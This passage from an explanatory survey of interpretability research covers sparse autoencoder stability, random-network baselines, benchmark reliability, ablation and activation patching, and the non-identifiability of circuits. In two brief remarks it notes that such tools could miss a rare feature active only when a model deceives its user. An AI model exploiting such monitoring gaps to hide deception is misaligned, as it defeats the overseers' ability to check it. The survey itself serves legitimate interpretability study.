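Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted new examples well (0.865 out of a maximum of 1). Its nearest partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of words. On average, though, latents that recurred across more seeds were easier to describe.

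Agreement also depends on the SAEs' design and training. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared between small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2 per cent after 5 million tokens to 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the full-data level at 5 million tokens, so reconstruction error alone would not have shown that the features were still changing.

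A more favourable reading comes from work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise. They found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. Two SAEs may therefore describe the same region of the activations with different axes. Take the four directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and compare them with

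½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Both sets span the same four-dimensional space. But every direction in one set has a similarity of only 0.5 or −0.5 to every direction in the other, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count none of them as shared. If this happens in SAEs, the subspace is a stable finding but the label on a single latent is not, because researchers attach labels to individual directions.

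SAEs can also agree between runs without revealing anything about the network. An SAE with fixed random directions, for example, would agree with itself perfectly. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started all its SAEs from the same seed. They suspect that this explains why another team had found matching latents in neighbouring layers.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine latents

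The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. When earlier researchers enlarged theirs, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If larger dictionaries only split latents in this way, they might be approaching a final list of features.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, examined this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction when added to it, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already contained, so they could only be used to replace existing latents.

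Some of the replacements resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, which suggests that larger dictionaries also combine features. They would do so because combining features can reduce the sparsity penalty. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes, each as a direction of length 1, with every colour perpendicular to every shape. A dictionary of six latents can rebuild a blue square as "blue" plus "square", for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary of nine can have a single "blue square" latent, which fires at √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The larger dictionary has the lower loss, although the network has no separate feature for blue squares.

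Leask and colleagues then trained further SAEs on the decoder directions of existing ones. A latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This is good evidence that the Einstein latent can be divided, but weaker evidence that the pieces are more basic, since they may depend on the seed and dictionary size of the new SAE. Leask and colleagues don't know whether a unique list of features exists, and advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

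### Interpretable latents in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs would also find interpretable latents in a network that had learned nothing. The same kind of null model had exposed the weakness of some probes. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers, and in another they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. As a control, they ran the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with random noise, using new noise every time the token occurred.

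The researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE. They gave a language model each latent's description and texts with some tokens marked, and asked it to judge whether the marks showed where the latent fired. The control scored near chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained ones, and in the largest model the results for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between them was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

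A latent in a random network can be easy to describe because it fires on one word. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's firing across tokens,

H = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's total firing that falls on token *t*. A latent that fires only on "awful" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different words has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed lower. So the SAEs did find different things in the two kinds of network, but the interpretability score missed the difference. Entropy can't replace that score, because the control had high entropy too and its latents meant nothing.

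### Recovering features that the researchers planted

A more direct test needs activations with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations using 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions with varying strengths. The researchers trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the activations were made. For each feature, they measured its similarity to the closest latent. They also computed explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average activation.

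In one version, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a type that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

The other version was more realistic, with a few common features and many rare ones. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common.

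These figures are less contradictory than they seem. The probability that a feature was active ranged from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common share *q* of the features therefore accounts for roughly

1 − 10^(−4.3*q*)

of all the occasions on which any feature is active. For *q* = 0.09, that is 59 per cent. An SAE can explain most of the variance by learning the common features and approximating the rest. Someone who wants a compact summary of the activations may be satisfied with that. Someone who is looking for a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model is deceiving its user, would probably miss it.

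The test leaves out correlations between features, which real networks have. Korznikov and colleagues also tried the four types of autoencoder on a public synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. The low recovery rates still depend on how the artificial data were made, and nobody knows which way of making them produces data like a language model's.

### SAEs with random parts

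On real activations nobody can count recovered features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked these scores by training SAEs in which some parts could not learn, or could learn only a little:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
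- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so chance largely fixes which inputs make each latent fire. The firing thresholds and the decoder still learn.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens, mainly using the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents. Besides interpretability, they scored each version on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing here measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. In causal editing, the experimenter copies selected latents from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving everything else unchanged.

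In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 in interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing. But no single baseline produced all three results, as the figures for BatchTopK SAEs show.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
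| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The sparse probing result is the most damaging. The task has two equally likely answers, so guessing scores 0.50. The frozen encoder, whose latents fire on largely arbitrary inputs, scores 0.64. Its margin over guessing is about 62 per cent of the trained SAE's (0.138 / 0.221, before rounding). With more than 70,000 latents, one will usually correlate with the concept by chance.

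The interpretability result is less damaging than it sounds because the score depends on when a latent fires. The soft-frozen version scored best, and its encoder is free to learn when each latent fires. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

A soft-frozen direction is also far from random. One with a similarity of exactly 0.8 to its starting direction *r* has the form

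*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* can be any direction perpendicular to *r*. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, *r* is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. Training can therefore point *u* at the feature and reach a similarity of about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of matching a feature to within 0.8, which is true but leaves room for a good deal of learning. They did try a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31. Causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

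Causal editing also has a high floor. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it leaves the rest alone but doesn't make the intended change. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is not far above that. In a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so similar scores there are little evidence about either kind of SAE.

Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of sparse probing and causal editing. So "nearly matched" fairly describes the best baseline on each score, but not random parts in general. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

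### Do the benchmarks track known features?

The scores could still be useful for ranking SAEs, even if partly random SAEs score well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined this for SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and correlated each benchmark score with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true feature directions.

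Two of the benchmarks measure how removing latents affects probes. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents tied to one class, such as nurses, and tests whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than probes for other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much removing the gender latents reduces the bias.

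| Benchmark | With few latents | With many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 (1 latent) | +0.49 (16) |
| Sparse probing, combined features | +0.48 (1) | +0.87 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10) | +0.60 (500) |
| SCR | +0.65 (10) | −0.64 (500) |

Sparse probing passed. TPP failed at its usual setting of 10 latents, and it correlated better with the truth on features that the SAEs had no room to learn than on features they could learn. SCR ranked SAEs in roughly the wrong order when many latents were removed. Even at 10, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when 500 latents were removed. Chanin advises against using TPP or SCR. He couldn't check automated interpretability or causal editing against the truth, because artificial features have no meaning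 in ordinary language.

Sparse probing can rank SAEs fairly well and still overstate how well all of them recover the true features. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This overstatement is consistent with the high scores of partly random SAEs.

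Noise also makes the rankings less reliable. Chanin scored one SAE five times, using a different benchmark seed each time. For sparse probing with one latent, two single-run scores had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is slightly more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. A version with 113 data sets instead of 5 needed a difference of only 0.004. When he compared four similar SAEs, only 7 of 34 scores differed between them by clearly more than chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

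### What the defenders can answer

One defence is that SAEs are for finding hypotheses. Kenny Peng and colleagues put this in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes readers click on a headline. An SAE latent leads her to the hypothesis that headlines with an unfinished story get more clicks, and she tests this on new headlines without the SAE. Her conclusion depends on that test, so it doesn't matter that an SAE trained with another seed would have led her to a different hypothesis.

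This defence answers the results on seeds and dictionary sizes, provided that a description can be useful without being the only one. It also fits the evidence that simpler methods do better once a researcher knows what she is looking for. Chanin cites work in which ordinary probes outperformed SAE-based ones, and prompting outperformed SAEs at steering a model. But the defence doesn't cover claims that a model lacks a feature. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. If 58 per cent of one SAE's latents have no counterpart in another, failing to find a latent for lying is poor evidence that the model has no such feature.

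For the random networks, Heap and colleagues offer a defence themselves. Text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences. If the input to a layer is *x* = D*z*, where *z* is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives

W*x* = (WD)*z*

The directions change but the sparse list stays the same, so an SAE that finds "awful" in a random network may be detecting something that is there. Experiments with small artificial networks support this, and suggest that random layers can increase sparsity. The random-network result therefore doesn't show that SAEs create the features they find. It does mean that an interpretable latent may reflect the text rather than anything the network learned, which matters a great deal to someone studying the model but little to the researcher with the headlines. This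 defence doesn't apply to the partly random SAEs, because in that case the network was trained and the randomness was in the SAE.

Better SAE designs could still fix seed dependence and poor recovery, since both already vary with the type of SAE. Thomas Fel and colleagues, for instance, described their Archetypal SAE for vision models as "stable" in the title of a 2025 paper. So far, however, success on one test has not carried over to others. TopK SAEs recovered the most planted features, but they were less stable across seeds than ReLU SAEs, and their partly random versions remained competitive on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new design to train the three baselines alongside it, on the same data and with several seeds, and to report the gap on each score separately.

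## Can experiments on a network single out one mechanism?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can give different lists of features. Experiments that alter the network might be more conclusive, because they test what its parts do. Researchers use these experiments to look for a mechanism, meaning an algorithm together with the parts of the network that carry it out. For example, someone might claim that a network compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other, and that three particular neurons hold the difference.

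### Removing parts and swapping activations

In an ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution by replacing its value with another, then records how the output changes. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average over many prompts, and resampling ablation uses its value on another prompt. Suppose a component's value *h* is 5 on one prompt and 4 on average, and the next step computes max(0, *h* − 2). The step gives 3 in the normal run, 2 after mean ablation and 0 after zero ablation. Zero ablation lowers the result by 3 and mean ablation lowers it by 1, so the component looks three times as important under zero ablation.

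In activation patching, the experimenter copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as three runs. In the first, a language model might read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, so it should predict "Juana". In the second, Juana gives the mango away, so it should predict "Kristi". The third repeats one of these runs with a single component's activation copied from the other.

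If copying from the first run into the second moves the prediction towards "Juana", the component carries enough information to change the answer. If copying in the other direction disrupts the prediction of "Juana", that prediction depended on what the component carried. The effect can be partial. If the model's score for "Juana" minus its score for "Kristi" is 3 in the first run, −3 in the second and 1.5 after patching, the patch has restored (1.5 + 3) / 6 = 75 per cent of the difference.

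Researchers combine many such experiments to find a circuit, a part of the network that might carry out the behaviour by itself. To measure circuit faithfulness, they ablate everything outside the circuit and compare its outputs with the full network's. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define the error of a circuit on *n* inputs as

error = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ 1[S(*x*ᵢ) = *g*(*x*ᵢ)]

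where S is the circuit, *g* is the full network and 1[…] is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. A circuit that gives the network's answer on 97 of 100 inputs has an error of 0.03. It has to match the network's mistakes too.

A faithful circuit shows where a behaviour comes from, but not which algorithm produces it. A researcher can instead start with a candidate algorithm and test it by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For example, XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs *a* and *b* is 1. A possible algorithm computes P = (*a* or *b*) and R = (*a* and *b*), then outputs 1 if P is 1 and R is 0. The researcher picks the activations that she thinks hold P, then runs the network on (0, 0) with those activations copied from a run on (1, 1).

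The normal output is 0 for both inputs. But with P from (1, 1) and R from (0, 0), the algorithm gives 1, so the network should also output 1. There are 16 ways to pair the four possible inputs, and the IIA for P is the share of pairs on which the network and algorithm agree. Agreement on 14 pairs would give an IIA of 0.875. This test is more demanding than comparing ordinary outputs, because the network may have to match an output that neither input normally produces.

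### Two pathways that each suffice

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence fits it and no other explanation of the allowed kind. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't identify either number, and measuring the sum more precisely wouldn't help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, including a lack of identifiability, which it illustrates with a network small enough to check by hand.

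The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components copy it, so A = X and B = X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some of the components and sets the others to 0. If it keeps only A, then B = 0 and the output is A, which equals X. The output is also X if the circuit keeps only B or keeps both, so all three circuits have zero error. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0.

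Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components and leaves the other two tied. No other general preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged.

Removing one component at a time can't single out a mechanism when two components, A and B, can each produce the output X. Without A, the output is still X because of B, and without B it is still X because of A. A researcher who ran only these two experiments might conclude that neither component matters. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a real language model in 2023. When they removed important parts of the model, other parts made up for the loss, which they called the hydra effect.

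It helps to set A or B directly and work out what each circuit predicts. If a circuit leaves out a component, setting that component doesn't change the circuit's output.

| Experiment | Full network | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

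Only the circuit with both components matches the full network in every row. Setting A to 1 is the same as copying its value from a run where X = 1, so these interventions are the swaps that IIA uses. Adding such experiments can never enlarge the set of perfect explanations, and here they reduce it from three to one.

In this example, the researcher already knows which components to test. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody has a general way to find the experiments that would reveal it. The number of candidate circuits also grows quickly. If there were *m* components copying X instead of two, any non-empty selection of them would reproduce the output, giving 2ᵐ − 1 perfect circuits. With ten copies, there would be 1,023 perfect circuits, and the ten containing just one copy would tie for smallest.

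### Every explanation of a very small network

The two-pathway network was built to be ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues tested whether ordinary training also produces ambiguity by training a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit in it as a separate network.

They found 85 circuits with zero error. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that together compute XOR. They counted a reading as consistent if interpreting the earlier activations and then applying the gate gave the same value as letting the network compute the next activation and then interpreting it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in all. This is an undercount, because they left out gates spread over several neurons and readings that differed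 only in swapping the labels 0 and 1.

These readings had to fit the activations, but they did not have to pass tests that changed a gate's value. In the second, stricter search, the researchers tried to match the intermediate steps of two XOR algorithms to groups of neurons and kept the matches with an IIA of 1. They found 159 perfect mappings, not counting those that a broader mapping already covered, and both algorithms had some.

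Two algorithms for XOR can both pass. Besides the one with P and R, there is one that computes U = (*a* and not *b*) and V = (*b* and not *a*), then outputs 1 if either is 1. Suppose the researcher copies a value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). Copying P should change the output to 1, while copying U should change nothing, because U is 0 in both runs. If the researcher looked for P and U in the same neurons, a single experiment would refute at least one of the algorithms. But each algorithm is tested with its own proposal about which neurons to look in, and a network with spare neurons can satisfy both. IIA scores one proposal at a time, so a perfect score for one doesn't exclude the other.

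Next they trained many networks on different logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five neurons. Among the networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

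Part of this growth occurs because larger networks have more sets of connections to search. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of *k* neurons and one output has *k*² + 3*k* connections, which is 10 for *k* = 2 and 40 for *k* = 5. The number of ways to select connections therefore rises from about a thousand to about a trillion, much faster than the number of explanations. The share of candidates that work may well fall as networks grow, but that does not help a researcher who has found one determine whether it is the right one.

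Training a network on several tasks reduced the ambiguity. With hidden layers of three neurons, the number of explanations fell as the network learned up to four logic gates at once. Beyond four, the change was no longer statistically significant. The number probably fell because a network learning more gates has fewer neurons left for duplicates.

This makes it hard to say what would happen in a language model, which has far more parts but also learns far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers have 128 neurons each, but they could search only the last layers, which have three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced the output. Any of these, joined to the unchanged early layers, reproduces the whole network's output, so the network has at least that many circuits. But the ambiguity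 they found was again in a part with very few neurons. They accept that larger models might behave differently, and ask anyone who thinks so to explain why the problem would go away.

### A map that does the work itself

Measuring interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) requires an alignment map, which is a rule for finding an algorithm's variables among the network's activations. The simplest map assigns each variable to particular neurons. A linear map first rotates the activations, so that a variable can lie along a direction shared by many neurons. After swapping a variable's value, the researcher inverts the map to get activations to put back into the network. Researchers often train the map to raise IIA, a method called distributed alignment search.

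The definition of IIA doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. Two of the conditions are that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and every possible output can be reached from some activations. A flexible enough map can then recognise the input from its activations, work out the value of the algorithm's variable, and, after a swap, choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep the inputs apart and turn the final activations into an answer.

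The proof shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone can find one from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. In one task, a small network receives four items and must determine whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". For an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, IIA fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in all three layers with non-linear maps. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network holds these equalities only in its earlier layers.

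They then tried networks with random weights, and the most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent. They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences like the one about the mango. The maps reached perfect IIA in randomly initialised models of every size they tried. The model with 410 million weights begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start.

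There is some evidence that these maps memorised their training examples. When the training and test sentences used different names, the map failed on the new names and IIA was low. A test on new names, or a comparison with random networks, would therefore expose some maps that do the computation themselves. But memorisation does not fully explain the results, since the maps did well on new test sentences as long as they contained familiar names.

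Another response is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope of a measure of what the model has learned. But a linear map, like a linear probe, can miss a variable that the network stores in another form. A researcher who concludes from a low score that the variable is absent is assuming that networks encode such variables linearly, and several studies have found variables that networks encode nonlinearly.

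Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Choosing between simple and complex probes poses much the same problem. They lean towards the linear map in this case but admit that they can't justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task.

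### One circuit, several scores

Measuring circuit faithfulness uses no alignment map, but the score depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the parts left out of the circuit. In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders reported that faithfulness scores change with the choice of ablation. The score also depends on which connections the experimenter keeps. Some researchers keep only the connections they selected, while others keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. Makou and colleagues found that the looser rule could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

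A score that is too high for every circuit might still rank circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on pairs of equal-sized circuits, using resampling ablation throughout. It gave each circuit a faithfulness score, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, and measured how often the circuit gives the full model's answer on new prompts (or, for one task, the correct answer). The paper calls a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

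One study ran four automatic methods for finding circuits on four language tasks. Even when the faithfulness score also used resampling, it misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs of circuits, depending on the method. The overall rate was 18.0 per cent with resampling, 27.6 per cent with mean ablation and 41.2 per cent with zero ablation. Better search methods can't fix this, because the search had already found the better circuit in each misranked pair.

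With resampling, though, most of these mistakes were small. The preferred circuit was worse by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, or one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. A separate experiment used new circuits made by replacing parts of published ones. In 333 of its 2,879 reversals under resampling (12 per cent), the preferred circuit was worse by at least 5 points. The high rates for mean and zero ablation are also harder to interpret, because the test on new prompts used resampling and so favoured scores that did the same.

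The two results also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Juana" a probability of 0.90 on one prompt and 0.51 on another, with the rest going to "Kristi".

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.51 | |
| Circuit 1 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 1 of 2 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 2 of 2 |

Circuit 1 is much closer to the model's probabilities, but its answer on the second prompt differs from the model's. A faithfulness score would rank circuit 1 higher and a count of matching answers would rank circuit 2 higher, and neither ranking is a mistake. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree in this way, which probably explains some of the small reversals. It is a less convincing explanation where a circuit loses 20 or more points.

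Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining parts, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacement values. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error also appeared on new prompts. They restored the full model's signals at some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. They had sorted these connections into groups, and in 60 pairs restoring about 5 per cent of the groups was enough.

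This is good evidence that the replacement values affect which circuit scores best. It doesn't give researchers a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may give a circuit information it would never have computed. As Geng and colleagues say, even a circuit that matches the model's answers on every new prompt may not be the mechanism the model uses.

### A pathway that is normally idle

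An intervention can also change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this in 2023 as an objection to subspace patching, in which the experimenter swaps the activations along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

A small invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose one activation is 1 for favourable film reviews and 0 for unfavourable ones, but no later part of the network reads it. A second activation affects the output, but it is 0 for every review. For a favourable review the pair is (1, 0), and for an unfavourable one it is (0, 0). Now the experimenter swaps the value along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from the favourable review into the unfavourable one. The result is

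(0, 0) + [(1, 0)·*v*] × *v* = (0.5, 0.5)

The second activation has gone from 0 to 0.5, so the output changes. In ordinary use, the first activation has no effect and the second never varies, so neither contributes to the network's response to sentiment. The experiment has activated a dormant pathway, which makes it look as if the network reads the review's sentiment from the diagonal direction.

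Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search in a 2024 reply. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued, among other things, that an explanation found with this method still lets a researcher predict and control what the network does. That is true in the example, where someone can push the output up or down by moving along the diagonal.

Méloux and colleagues consider the debate resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation. That seems right when the goal is control, but the reply does not answer Makelov's objection for anyone who wants to know how the network produces its ordinary outputs. (Whether an explanation has to be true or only useful is a larger dispute between realists and pragmatists.) The example also suggests that researchers can check a swap by comparing the activations after it with those that occur in normal runs. Here,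 the swap gives the second activation a value that it never takes in normal runs.

### When do two circuits amount to one mechanism?

Having thousands of explanations is less of a problem if most of them are equivalent, which depends on what counts as a difference. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this rule, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are incompatible. Someone who asks only which algorithm the network uses would consider them equivalent, since both copy the input to the output.

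*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a more general criterion, which ties equivalence to a set of experiments. Let S*ₑ*(*q*) be the answer that explanation *e* gives to a question *q*, such as "What will the output be if I set A to 1?" Two explanations *e* and *e*′ are then equivalent for a set of questions Q if

S*ₑ*(*q*) = S*ₑ*′(*q*) for every *q* in Q

The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equivalent if Q contains only questions about ordinary outputs, but not if Q includes questions about setting A or B. When several explanations remain equivalent, the paper recommends that researchers report the whole group instead of picking one. For ordinary outputs, they would therefore report that either pathway would suffice. Researchers can also agree in advance to ignore some differences, such as swapped labels.

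Méloux and colleagues mention a stricter standard that would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. This standard would rule out the circuit with only A, because B can change the output and leaving it out would therefore be unjustified.

Makou and colleagues studied the question of equivalence in real language models. They used a copying task in which a model reads a series of unrelated words, then sees the beginning of the series again and has to supply the next word. Four versions of the task each used words from a different frequency band, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth used a natural mixture. For each version, they ran an automatic method to find circuits three times on each of five Pythia models, the largest of which has 1.4 billion weights. This gave 75 circuits.

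The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. These differences do not establish that the models handle rare words by a special mechanism, because connections found only with words from one frequency band also helped with words from the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between runs on rare and common words did not disturb the computation either. Repeated searches with words from the same band also gave different circuits, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the search.

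A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a task with two rules, one for copying a word from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the tests could reliably detect an advantage for words from a circuit's own band only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They could also miss specialisation within a component or at particular positions in the text.

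These circuits seem to overlap, unlike the circuits with only A and only B. Removing A leaves the two-pathway network working, because B is a complete substitute. When Makou and colleagues removed the connections of the circuits they had used to set up their method, the models' accuracy on the copying task fell to zero, so the models evidently had no complete substitute elsewhere. If circuits share an indispensable core and vary only in their extra connections, a researcher can run the search several times and keep the connections that appear in most runs, as Makou and colleagues recommend. The same procedure would fail on the two-pathway network if each run returned A or B at random, because it would report whichever came up more often.

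The results are good evidence that the models copy rare and common words by the same computation, but they don't identify the algorithm. Each of the 85 XOR circuits had hundreds of consistent interpretations, so knowing that a computation happens in the same place across circuits can still leave open what the computation is. To decide between two algorithms for copying, a researcher would need to find a swap for which the algorithms would produce different outputs from the same activations.

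## Are measured properties relative to the framework that defines them?

Young's three classifiers gave three different rates of chain-of-thought faithfulness for the same answers, and he took this as evidence against treating faithfulness as an objective property of a model. Someone could argue the same about circuits, because their scores change with the ablation method. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which of the researcher's choices caused the results to differ.

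### Units, instruments, definitions and explanations

Changing the unit of measurement changes the number but not the property being measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86, and the ratio is only 1.63. Questionnaire scores have the same problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, a score of 4 is twice a score of 2, but if the publisher renumbers the scale to run from 0 to 4, those scores become 3 and 1, and the ratio becomes 3. A formula converts one set of numbers into the other, so researchers don't need to argue about which is right. They only have to avoid claims, such as "twice as agreeable", that are no longer true after the conversion.

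A result can also depend on the instrument. Two judge models given the same written definition may label the same answer differently. Since the researcher wants both to measure the same thing, at least one is wrong.

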